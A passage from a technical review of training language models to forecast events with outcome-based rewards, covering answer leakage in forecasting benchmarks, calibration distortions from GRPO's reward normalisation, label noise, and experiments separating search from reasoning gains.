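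Paleka and colleagues looked for this flaw in two datasets. In the first, Halawi and colleagues had kept questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of them had resolved early in a way that gives away the answer. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was "Yes". In the second, Tao and colleagues had kept questions that resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% of them had the same flaw.

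A model can benefit from learning that questions with distant deadlines nearly always resolve "Yes", even if it never works out when its trainers collected the questions. If it would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.2 on these questions, correctly predicting 10% of the dataset with certainty would improve its overall score by 0.02. The 14-billion-parameter model from Turtel and colleagues gained about as much from outcome training, although on a different dataset.

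Newer benchmarks haven't entirely avoided the problem. Some of the March 2026 Polymarket questions from Wang and colleagues had deadlines up to 671 days away, around the end of 2027. Their paper came out in October 2026, so a question with that deadline could only be in the set if it had resolved early. Their July benchmark includes only Polymarket questions that had resolved by 16 September, and one of their example questions for it is whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. If this question is in the benchmark, the two dates show that the answer was almost certainly "Yes".

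A filter meant to make questions harder can also go wrong. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,568 resolved Polymarket events for training and testing forecasting agents. They dropped events with too little trading or news coverage, and those whose price hardly moved. They also dropped events where the market price already implied that the eventual outcome was nearly certain, since these would be trivial.

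As described, that last rule depends on the outcome. Suppose the market gives 97% to each of 100 events and is right about 97 of them. The rule removes those 97 and keeps the three upsets. A model trained on what remains could wrongly learn that near-certain events don't happen. Removing every event with an extreme price, whatever its outcome, would avoid this.

### Repeated templates

Some benchmarks generate questions from templates. ForecastBench does this with public databases. When Paleka and colleagues reviewed it, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. Murphy's sample from late 2025 contains 40 questions from that database and 40 based on Wikipedia pages. The shares in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* show how much the template alone reveals about the answer.

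| Template | Questions | Resolved "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Will conflict events in a country exceed ten times their usual number? | 20 | 0% |
| Will conflict events in a country exceed their usual number? | 20 | 25% |
| Will there be a vaccine for a given disease? | 20 | 0% |
| Will a chess player's rating rise by at least 1%? | 10 | 0% |
| Will a chess player's world ranking be as high or higher? | 5 | 80% |
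| Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 5 | 100% |

Of the 40 Wikipedia questions, 22.5% resolved "Yes", and forecasting 22.5% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.174. Forecasting the "Yes" share for each question's template would lower the score to 0.02, though this slightly overstates the method's accuracy because the shares come from the same questions. Murphy writes that these questions are often answerable "from the structure of the question itself".

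Most of these are sound reference-class frequencies, not flaws in how the questions were written. But the benchmark gives credit for the same few facts repeatedly. A model could improve on these questions by learning half a dozen frequencies, and the improvement would be very little evidence of how it handles a question about a ceasefire.

### What a weak classifier found

Paleka and colleagues tested how well a model could predict answers from the wording of questions alone. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, without giving it any articles. They split the questions by time to keep later events out of the training data. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the two answers so that always giving the same one would score 50%. For questions with four options, DeBERTa was given the question and the options and had to pick a letter, so guessing would score 25%.

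| Questions | Chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| The same method rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The paper is inconsistent about the top result. Its main text reports accuracies of over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, while its appendix reports up to 80% on the four-option ones. The table follows the appendix because it describes the experiment in more detail. If the main text is right, DeBERTa covered about 60% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy instead of 73%. Either way, a model that could not have known about the events answered most of the questions correctly.

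Better question writing made answers much harder to predict from the wording, but DeBERTa still scored well above chance. The wording revealed much less on Metaculus and Manifold, where people write the questions before the events. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions. If there were 400, an accuracy of 55% would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so the Metaculus result might be barely distinguishable from chance.

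On an ordinary sample of Metaculus questions, always answering "No" would be right about 70% of the time. This experiment removes that simplest shortcut by using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, so DeBERTa's 55% measures what the wording reveals beyond the overall share of questions that resolve "No".

How much DeBERTa's 55% accuracy could improve its Brier score depends on how its correct answers are spread across the questions. If it has a 55% chance of being right on every question, its best possible Brier score is 0.2475, only 0.0025 better than always saying 50%. If it is always right on a tenth of the questions and no better than chance on the rest, its accuracy is still 55%, but it could score 0.225, an improvement of 0.025. The true figure for a well-calibrated classifier must lie between these two. Even the larger improvement is smaller than the 0.04 available from learning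 that 30% of Metaculus questions resolve "Yes", so training on questions like these rewards learning the overall share more than learning the wording patterns DeBERTa found.

A weak classifier's success shows that the questions contain information that is easy to learn, and that a high score on them isn't enough to demonstrate forecasting ability. It doesn't show that a larger model with access to news relies on the same information. Like the classifiers that labeled a hypothesis without its premise, DeBERTa may also be using some real knowledge of the world, although Paleka and colleagues believe it learns only easy shortcuts.

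A weak classifier's failure to predict answers from the wording of questions doesn't rule out that a larger model could, because a larger model knows far more and can notice subtler patterns. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues found that their trained model's Brier score was 0.035 better than the original model's when both saw only the question. That gain is larger than DeBERTa's accuracy on Metaculus would allow, but the comparison is loose because the questions differ and *AlphaBet*'s gain may come partly from correcting the overall level of the model's forecasts.

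General-purpose models without access to news gain much less from the wording. On the March 2026 Polymarket questions from Wang and colleagues, three such models had Brier scores between 0.150 and 0.167, compared with 0.173 for always forecasting the share of questions in the set that resolved "Yes". On the agent-written questions, only one of three models beat the equivalent constant forecast. Unlike a model trained on questions from the same source, these models had no way of knowing that one set leaned towards "No" and the other towards "Yes".

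### Do paired questions and early writing help?

One remedy for news-derived questions is to pair each with a similar question that resolves the other way. Dai and colleagues used software to create the second question by making small changes to the first, as some of the DeBERTa researchers had done in earlier work. Pairing should make the two answers equally common. It should also make the wording useless for predicting the answer, as long as altered questions can't be told apart from originals.

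Paleka and colleagues found that the process still produced questions that nobody would have asked in advance. If DeBERTa did exceed 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, as the main text reports, it did so despite the pairing, possibly because the alterations have a recognizable style. For example, if the original mentions 133,500 cases and the altered version a round number, a classifier can distinguish them.

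Writing questions before the event is more reliable, because a writer can't leak an outcome that doesn't exist yet. The low DeBERTa scores on Metaculus and Manifold are some evidence that this works. But it doesn't balance the overall shares of "Yes" and "No" (70.6% of the answers from Bosse and colleagues were still "No"), or remove patterns such as institutions acting slowly.

Resolving the questions can also introduce a pattern. An AI system that searches for an event and finds nothing will tend to conclude that it didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a US attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about. But the same reasoning led the search agents to the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. If such mistakes were common, a model could learn that questions about obscure events get recorded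 as "No", whatever happened. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found one false "Yes" and one false "No", which shows no bias in either direction, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

### Waiting for the deadline

Researchers can fully fix the flaw behind the Queen Elizabeth example by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. Paleka and colleagues recommend this rule. In practice, it would usually mean selecting questions by their deadline instead of by whether they have resolved.

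Suppose people write 100 questions in January, each about whether an event will happen by the end of December, and 20 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 10 questions have resolved, all "Yes". A researcher who collects the resolved questions then will get a set that is 100% "Yes", but waiting until the following January would give all 100 questions and the true share of 20%.

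The rule removes this particular leak as a matter of logic, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. However, it leaves fewer questions, mostly ones with short deadlines. *Forecast-Dojo* has a similar-sounding rule that events must open and close within a fixed period. But a market can close early when the event happens, so that rule protects against the leak only if "close" means the scheduled closing date.

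### Questions without a default answer

Free-form questions are the best-tested way to remove the default "No", because Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on them. The team had to work hard to keep the questions from revealing the answers.

Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 news articles and had one model write up to three questions from each, for a total of about 745,000. A second model rejected 60% of these, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer, and then kept the best question from each article. That left about 157,000 questions. Many of them contained their own answers, even though the first model had been instructed to avoid this. The second model fixed about 90% of these by rewriting them, and the team removed the rest by searching for the exact answer text. Finally, the team dropped questions with numerical answers and those that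 resolved before 2024, which left about a third of the 157,000.

The damage from training without this clean-up is the clearest experimental evidence that clues to the answer in a question's wording can harm outcome training, not just inflate test scores.

The search for the exact answer catches only literal giveaways, so a question can still hint at its answer. To address a related problem, the team took its test questions from different news outlets than its training questions, so that a model couldn't succeed by learning the habits of particular publications. But the training and test questions all came from news and were made in the same basic way, so this precaution wouldn't reveal patterns common to all news-derived questions.

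Questions about dates and numbers have no default answer either. A forecaster has to spread probability over the possible dates or values. Lee and colleagues note that recent training work had converted such questions into yes-or-no ones, and they leave to future research whether training on the original questions directly would be better. Converting them brings back the problem of who picks the threshold.

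Numerical and multiple-choice questions may be harder to answer well without knowing the subject. In the spring 2025 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, on a scale where negative scores mean that the bots did worse. The bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. This would fit with bots relying on default answers when they can. But only 17 questions were multiple-choice and 21 numerical, and Metaculus had left the permitted range out of the prompt for numerical questions, so the difference may have other causes.

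Asking a model to compare two options is another way to keep it from relying on a default answer. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Models without special training were right about 50% of the time. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model that could look up earlier papers was right about 77% of the time on 1,500 pairs from after its knowledge cutoff. It could not have done this just by learning how often the answer is "Yes", as long as the better idea was equally likely to be listed first or second. The model might still have learned something superficial, such as that ideas described in a certain style tend to win.

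### Inventing a different outcome

All of these remedies change which questions a model sees. Lee and colleagues instead propose keeping the question and changing what happened. For example, SpaceX's third Starship launch, in March 2024, was successful, but they would invent a version in which it failed. The model would read real articles up to some date and fictional ones after that, perhaps including a report of trouble in an engine test, and then forecast the launch.

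They invented a version of the launch so that a model couldn't use its memory of the real one to answer without reading the articles. The method should also work against shortcuts in the wording. If the same question appears once with articles pointing to success and once with articles pointing to failure, its wording can't predict the answer, so a model has to read the articles to improve its score.

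Much would depend on how often each outcome appears. To avoid distorting how common events are, Lee and colleagues would have a model estimate how likely the event was at the moment when the two stories diverge, then use that probability to decide which events to include. This would preserve realistic frequencies, but also the reward for learning them. Making both outcomes equally common would remove that reward, but the resulting model would predict "Yes" half the time and need correcting before anyone used it.

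The fictional articles could also give away the answer. A model that knows the outcome when it writes a news story may hint at it more clearly than a reporter could, and the forecaster might learn to spot invented articles instead of weighing their content. Lee and colleagues propose checking the articles for consistency and for similarity to real news. They cite question-answering research in which training on altered documents made models rely more on retrieved information, but they did not test the idea on forecasting.

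## How the training algorithm changes the model's probabilities

A proper score is highest on average when a model states its true probability, but GRPO converts the scores into advantages before using them to train the model. One common conversion reinforces forecasts that are too extreme. If a trained model assigns too high a probability to "No", the cause may therefore be the algorithm rather than the outcome rewards.

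### Dividing by the spread

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from that average. This does little harm in mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that in an idealized version of the algorithm, the division only rescales the chance of a correct answer, so the model still does best by answering correctly as often as possible.

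In forecasting, the standard deviation of the rewards depends on what happens. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.20 and 0.05. With the Brier reward, the 0.05 forecast gets 0.0375 more if the event doesn't happen, and the 0.20 forecast gets 0.2625 more if it does. On average, the accurate forecast of 0.20 gets 0.0225 more. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when there are only two rewards, dividing by their standard deviation preserves only which was higher. The 0.05 forecast gets the higher reward four times out of five, so training reinforces it.

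Larger groups keep more of the information about size, but the division still shrinks the large penalty for a low forecast when the event happens. Turtel and colleagues avoided the division in their Polymarket experiments partly because a model needs those rare, large penalties to learn calibration. They also noted that undivided rewards are less likely to destabilize training because the Brier score has a fixed range.

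In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the division directly. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own chance of "Yes". A tiny model received only the category and output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so it could learn only how often each category resolved "Yes". Its reward was the logarithmic score.

Without the division, the model learned these frequencies almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error of 0.002. With it, the model forecast 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above, which raised the error to 0.239. Its accuracy stayed at 75%, because moving a forecast from 20% to 1% doesn't change which side of 50% it is on. But its forecasts no longer distinguished a category with a 10% chance from one with a 40% chance, and recalibrating them later could not recover the difference. The probability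 that a randomly chosen "Yes" question got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "No" question fell from 0.82 to 0.75 (counting ties as half).

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. The model predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes absent from the training data, its calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave errors of 0.04 or less.

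The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical harm. Bereket and Leskovec measured all the GRPO models at the same late point in training, although standard GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. A team that monitored this reward and stopped training when it fell would have seen less damage.

### Where the division pushes a forecast

In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues derive the forecast that the divided rewards favour. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and let sd(k) be the standard deviation of the model's rewards when k happens. GRPO adds a small constant, e, to avoid dividing by zero. To get the distorted target, one calculates

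q(k) / (sd(k) + e)

for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the standard deviations are all equal, the target is the true distribution. Otherwise, outcomes with a smaller standard deviation get too much probability.

The Brier score makes this easy to work out for a yes-or-no question if the model's forecasts are close together. Suppose they cluster around m with a small standard deviation s. The reward is −p² for "No" and −(1 − p)² for "Yes", so the standard deviations of the rewards are approximately

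sd(No) = 2ms and sd(Yes) = 2(1 − m)s

If the true chance is 20% and the forecasts cluster around 0.2, the divisors are 1.6s for "Yes" and 0.4s for "No". Ignoring e, this gives 0.2 / 1.6s = 0.125/s for "Yes" and 0.8 / 0.4s = 2/s for "No". When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the target for "Yes" is 0.125 / 2.125, or about 6%. So the update pushes forecasts that were already correct down towards 6%.

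This is a small-spread approximation, and it fails when the forecasts vary widely. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion. In the approximation, though, the result has a simple form:

target odds = true odds × current forecast's odds

As the forecasts fall, the target falls further. The table shows what would happen if the model reached each target before the next update.

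| True chance | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 30.8% | 22.9% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 96.7% |

*Targets for a model whose forecasts start at the true chance, using the small-spread approximation.*

Real training takes much smaller steps in the same direction. The logarithmic score gives the same odds formula, which is consistent with the collapse to 0.01 and 0.99 in Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment.

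The division can improve forecasts at first. If a model's forecasts cluster around 80% for an event with a 20% chance, the successive targets are 50%, 20% and 6%, so the forecasts move toward the right answer and then past it. Ye and colleagues stress that the distortion can flatten forecasts as well as sharpen them, and that their formula describes the push at one moment, for large groups and fixed evidence, so it can't be used to predict with certainty where training will end.

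On a set where 20% of questions resolve "Yes", a model that ignores the evidence would drift from 0.2, the best constant forecast, towards 0. By the time its forecast reached 0.01, its Brier score would have worsened from 0.16 to 0.196. Training can therefore make a model nearly certain of "No" when only a modest majority of questions resolve that way, even though the score is proper.

### Removing the division from a forecasting model

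Ye and colleagues trained their news-searching model with and without the division, keeping everything else the same, and repeated the comparison with a logarithmic reward. Most of their test events have several possible outcomes, so their Brier score sums the squared errors over all options and ranges from 0 to 2. The test had 3,188 forecasts on 230 events.

| Training reward | Division | Invalid forecasts | Brier score |
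|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 10 | 0.779 |
| Logarithmic | No | 13 | 0.687 |

On this benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. The model trained with the division and the logarithmic reward did no better than equal probabilities.

About half of the gap between the two models trained with the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, which get the worst possible score of 2. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them. Excluding invalid forecasts would leave scores of about 0.714 and 0.672. The two models trained with the logarithmic reward give clearer evidence, because they produced about the same small number of invalid forecasts. On questions where both models in a pair gave valid forecasts, removing the division still gave significantly better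 scores with either reward.

The share of forecasts whose top choice was correct didn't differ significantly between models trained with and without the division. The researchers split the Brier score into Murphy's terms and found that reliability worsened much more than discrimination did. The models trained with the division were too confident, and became more so as training went on. The formula would produce this pattern if the likelier outcomes also had smaller standard deviations.

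Research on other tasks also suggests that the division changes what models learn. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies rewards that depend on the other answers in a group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one such case, by the paper's calculations, the division shifts the probabilities a model settles on by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended up within 0.01 of the calculated values. The shift rose and fell with the size of the group, so a team can't assume that larger groups will fix the problem.

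*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence in their answers, also leaves out the division, citing Bereket and Leskovec. Leaving it out may not always be enough, however. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains a model to state how confident it is that it will complete a task. The method has no division, but it includes a bonus that is largest at 50% confidence, to stop the model from always answering 0 or 1. The bonus also rewards the model for stating a confidence closer to 50% than its actual estimate, and the stated confidence levels became somewhat worse at ranking likely successes above likely failures.

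The algorithm accounts for part of the dispute, and leaving out the division is an easy remedy. But several of the main forecasting results came from models trained without the division, so it can't explain any shortcuts those models learned. Chandak and colleagues left it out, and Turtel and colleagues got their best Polymarket results with ReMax, which doesn't use it. Even without the division, a proper score doesn't stop a model from relying on the wording of a question alone.

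### Models that answered 50% to everything

Outcome training can also fail in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, describes training Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models could read Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date, but they consistently ended up answering 50% to every question.

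If the questions leaned towards "No", as Metaculus questions usually do, these models had failed to learn even the dataset's base rate. Levy suggests that outcomes are too noisy for efficient training at this scale, but one model of this size, the 14-billion-parameter model from Turtel and colleagues, improved after training on 10,000 Polymarket questions.

To study the noise separately, Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on school arithmetic problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. In the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a probability and drew a random outcome from it, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of counting as 100 and a 60% chance of counting as 0. The reward then depended on how close the model's answer was to the drawn number. In the third,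 the reward depended only on whether the model used the right format.

Levy then checked how often the model gave the original correct answer after 512 training examples.

| Reward based on | Share of original answers correct |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | about 75% |
| Format only | about 67.5% |
| A random outcome | about 65% (standard deviation 2.5 points between runs) |

Levy concludes that the random outcomes did harm in most runs, but the evidence is weak because the average is only one standard deviation below the format-only result. The gap between random outcomes and correct answers is much more convincing, at about four standard deviations.

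The 512 examples may have been too few for luck to average out. If the right answer is 40% and the model says 50%, it would take nearly 400 problems with the same error for the average advantage of saying 40% to reach twice its standard error. But arithmetic problems have different answers, so no single correction applies to all of them.

In a note added on 25 October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the thesis experiments used GRPO with the division. The arithmetic and Wikipedia experiments took place before Bereket and Leskovec published their finding. Levy regrets not removing the division from the outcome-based training and believes that keeping it weakens those results.

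The division is a plausible cause of the poor arithmetic score. By the small-spread approximation, it would push a model that correctly answers 40 towards 31, so it could make right answers wrong however many examples there were. It's a less obvious explanation for the collapse to 50%, because it usually pushes forecasts away from 50%. That collapse might be due to the noise, or to small models getting little useful information from Wikipedia, but no experiment in the thesis distinguishes these explanations. Levy's main experiments avoided the noise by training on market prices instead.

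### Exceptions that the model rarely tries

Even with the division removed, GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple text game. The player has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time, but some locks have changed, and only the hammer opens those. A failure of the key looks the same in both cases, so the player has to judge whether it was bad luck or a changed lock.

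If 5% of locks have changed, one failure raises the chance that the player's lock has changed to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. A player with only one try left should switch to the hammer once that chance passes about 44%. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched with exactly these probabilities. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

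They then applied GRPO without the division, rewarding the models only for getting out of the room in time. The models became more decisive. They now chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% of the time after two. So training made the models more likely to choose whichever tool was better given the evidence, rather than making them stick with the key because it usually works.

This changed when the switch was rare in the original games. The researchers made new sets of games in which most players kept trying the key for too long, and ran GRPO 30 times at each level of rarity.

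| Share of decisions after two failures in which the player switched | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 23 | 21 of 30 |
| About 1 in 115 | 10 of 30 |
| 1 in 232 or fewer (three levels) | 0 of 90 |

In the 90 failed runs, training also cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Choosing the key kept earning rewards, and the models almost never tried the hammer.

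The number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted which runs would learn the switch. A run had even odds of learning it when the expected number of such groups, calculated from the model before training, was about 35. More training could therefore make up for the switch being rare. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. Adding the division back made the switch harder to learn, because runs then needed about one and a half times as many successful groups.

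Forecasting may have a similar problem, though this is an inference that nobody has tested with forecasting questions. On most questions about change by a deadline, "nothing will change" is the equivalent of the key. Occasionally a detail in the news, such as a signed decree, should override it. If the model almost never notices such details, training has very few good answers to reinforce, while answers that rely on the status quo keep earning high rewards.

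Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training questions contain a decisive detail of this kind, and that the model uses it in one answer out of 100. With eight answers per question, the chance that a group contains at least one such answer is about 8%, so the whole training set would have only one or two such groups on average. The threshold of 35 applies to that game and training method, but one or two is still very few.

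The game is an imperfect parallel because its reward is all or nothing. A forecaster can improve gradually, since a forecast of 0.30 gets a higher reward than one of 0.05 when the event happens, even if the ideal forecast was 0.90. A pretrained language model may also include decisive details in its reasoning far more often than one time in 100. The problem is more likely to affect unusual reasoning steps than the final forecast.

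In runs where the model learned to switch tools, it usually learned to do so for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool at once. In one run, these included a pair for which it had never tried the alternative during training. The model had learned a general rule, to try the other tool after the usual one fails. If forecasting works the same way, a model that learned from a few dozen cases to look for decisive details might do so on every topic.

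Repeating training problems, one of the remedies, is harder to use for forecasting. In the game, showing a model the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated forecasting questions, their model overfit severely. A forecasting team would therefore need more questions instead, especially ones in which the evidence overturns the usual answer.

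### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Mistakes in resolving questions also change which forecast earns the most. If a fraction r of outcomes has the wrong label, regardless of the question, an event with probability p will appear in the data as "Yes" with probability

r + (1 − 2r)p

A proper score rewards the model for predicting the label, so the best forecast is the probability that the question will be labeled "yes". If 5% of labels are wrong, that probability is 23% for an event with a 20% chance of happening and 5% for an impossible event.

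The logarithmic score is especially sensitive, because a single wrong label can turn a confident and correct forecast into an enormous penalty. Paleka and colleagues work through a toy model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their forecaster knows these probabilities but can set a limit t, never forecasting below t or above 1 − t. The best limit is

t = 2r / (1 + 2r)

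In earlier work, Paleka and others found error rates of 1–5% when they resolved questions with an AI search tool. If 1% of labels are wrong, the forecaster should keep its probabilities between about 2% and 98%. If 5% are wrong, it should keep them between about 9% and 91%. These limits help only slightly in this model because few events have extreme probabilities. With 5% of labels wrong, the limit improves the average penalty only from 0.550 to 0.545. It would help more on a set with many near-certain "No" answers.

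Trainers often cap the logarithmic penalty instead, which creates a smaller problem. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when an event happens. They show that the capped score is no longer strictly proper. If an event has a 0.05% chance, a forecast of 0 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 0.05% when the event happens, and a slightly better score when it doesn't.

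## How much of the gain depends on reading evidence

A model that searches the news before it forecasts can improve by finding better articles, by drawing better conclusions from them, or by starting from more sensible probabilities before it reads anything. Only the first two depend on evidence, but all three lower the Brier score. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues tried to measure the three effects separately. They collected the articles that a model found before and after outcome training, then had several models forecast from each collection and without any articles.

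### Training a model to do its own research

The researchers started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. It came out on 28 July 2025, before the training forecasts, which run from August 2025 to February 2026. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events from *Forecast-Dojo*. Nearly two thirds of these events have more than two possible outcomes, such as a football match that could end in a draw.

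The model forecasts each event on three to ten dates, which gives 3,965 event-date pairs. On each date it can search a news archive, open articles and run short programs, for example to turn past counts into a base rate. The search tool returns only articles dated on or before that day. After at most 200 tool calls, the model gives a probability for every possible outcome.

Training uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and compares 16 attempts at each pair. The reward is the negative Brier score, with penalties for malformed answers and calls to nonexistent tools. The model becomes more likely to make search queries that tend to lead to good forecasts, even though nobody labels any article as useful.

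The main test has 230 later events from *Forecast-Dojo*, averaging about eight possible outcomes each, and 797 event-date pairs. The second test has 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. Both cover March to May 2026. As in the experiment on GRPO's division, Brier scores run from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
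| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air in Murphy's system, untrained | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

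Training brought the model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first test and close to it on the second. The market was still well ahead. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye et al.) reports a Brier score of 0.498 and an accuracy of 64.5% for the Polymarket price, though traders can use information that isn't in the archive. OpenForecaster's training method, which supplies fixed articles instead of letting the model search, helped the same model much less.

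The rise in accuracy is the best sign in the table that the model learned to pick outcomes better. If it had only made its forecasts less extreme, the same outcome would usually have remained the most likely. However, Murphy's step-by-step search system achieved more than half of the improvement in Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo* without any training. The comparison somewhat favors his system because it averages four forecasts before scoring and the others don't. On FutureX, his system helped far less than training did.

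### Why several dates helped

To test whether forecasting on several dates mattered, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with one date per event. They spread these dates evenly over the early, middle and late parts of the events' lives, and kept the number of attempts per training step the same. Using several dates improved the Brier score by a further 0.042. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

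One explanation is that the model learned how much a given piece of news should count at different distances from the deadline. Another is that its training material was more varied. Each training step used 128 pairs, so the single-date version went through its training set in about 8 steps and the multiple-date version in about 31. Both versions were trained on each event's outcome equally often, so memorizing outcomes should have hurt them about equally. But the single-date version repeated the same dates more often, and probably many of the same articles. Training on 3,965 different events with one date each would show whether the gain depends on using the same event at several dates or whether any new material would produce it.

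Training helps more on forecasts made long before the deadline, but that doesn't settle whether the model has become better at reading evidence. Weeks before a deadline there is often little decisive news, and a forecaster can improve a lot just by being less confident.

Another version carried a notebook of evidence from one date to the next. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than starting fresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for each date gives no credit for notes that help on a later one.

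### Two ways to miss the best forecast

The information gap and the reporting gap, introduced earlier, have an exact relationship under the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, write q for the best probability that the whole archive supports on a given date, h for the best probability that the articles the model found support, and p for the probability it states. Provided that no later information leaks in, the model's average shortfall is

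average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. Suppose a model finds one article about a planned merger. In half of the cases with an article like this, the full archive would justify a forecast of 70%, and in the other half, 30%. The best forecast from the article alone is therefore 50%, but the model forecasts 80%. Its information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and its reporting gap is 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.13, which equals the mean squared difference between the model's forecast and the full-archive forecast: (0.1² + 0.5²)/2.

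Better searching could remove the 0.04. The remaining 0.09 could arise because the model drew the wrong conclusion about the merger from the article, or because it drew the right conclusion but gave too extreme a number. Both errors count as reporting, but only the first is a failure to reason from the evidence.

Nobody can observe q or h for a real event, so these gaps can't be measured directly. Ye and colleagues instead changed one part of the process at a time.

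### Swapping the articles and the readers

Each of the 797 test pairs had eight saved collections of articles, four found by the untrained model and four by the trained one. Each collection included the search results and the text of any articles the model had opened, but not its queries, reasoning or calculations. Four models then forecast from each collection without tools: the untrained and trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The last two had no part in the training. Each model also forecast from the question alone.

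| Reader | No articles | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

*Brier scores on the same 797 pairs of event and date.*

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of better searching. All four readers did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, a small but statistically significant improvement for each. Two unrelated models also benefited, so the trained model must have found articles that were more useful in general, not just to itself.

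Changing which model read the articles made a much bigger difference. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 or 0.060, depending on whose articles they read. Without articles, it still won by 0.035, about three fifths as much, and that gain can't come from better reading of the news.

When each model reads articles it found itself, the trained model's Brier score is 0.074 lower than the untrained model's. Training lowers the score by 0.035 when neither model reads any articles, and by a further 0.025 when both read the same ones. The remaining 0.014 comes from finding better articles. By this rough division, slightly more than half of the gain depends on evidence. The division assumes that whatever helped without articles helps just as much with them, which may not be true.

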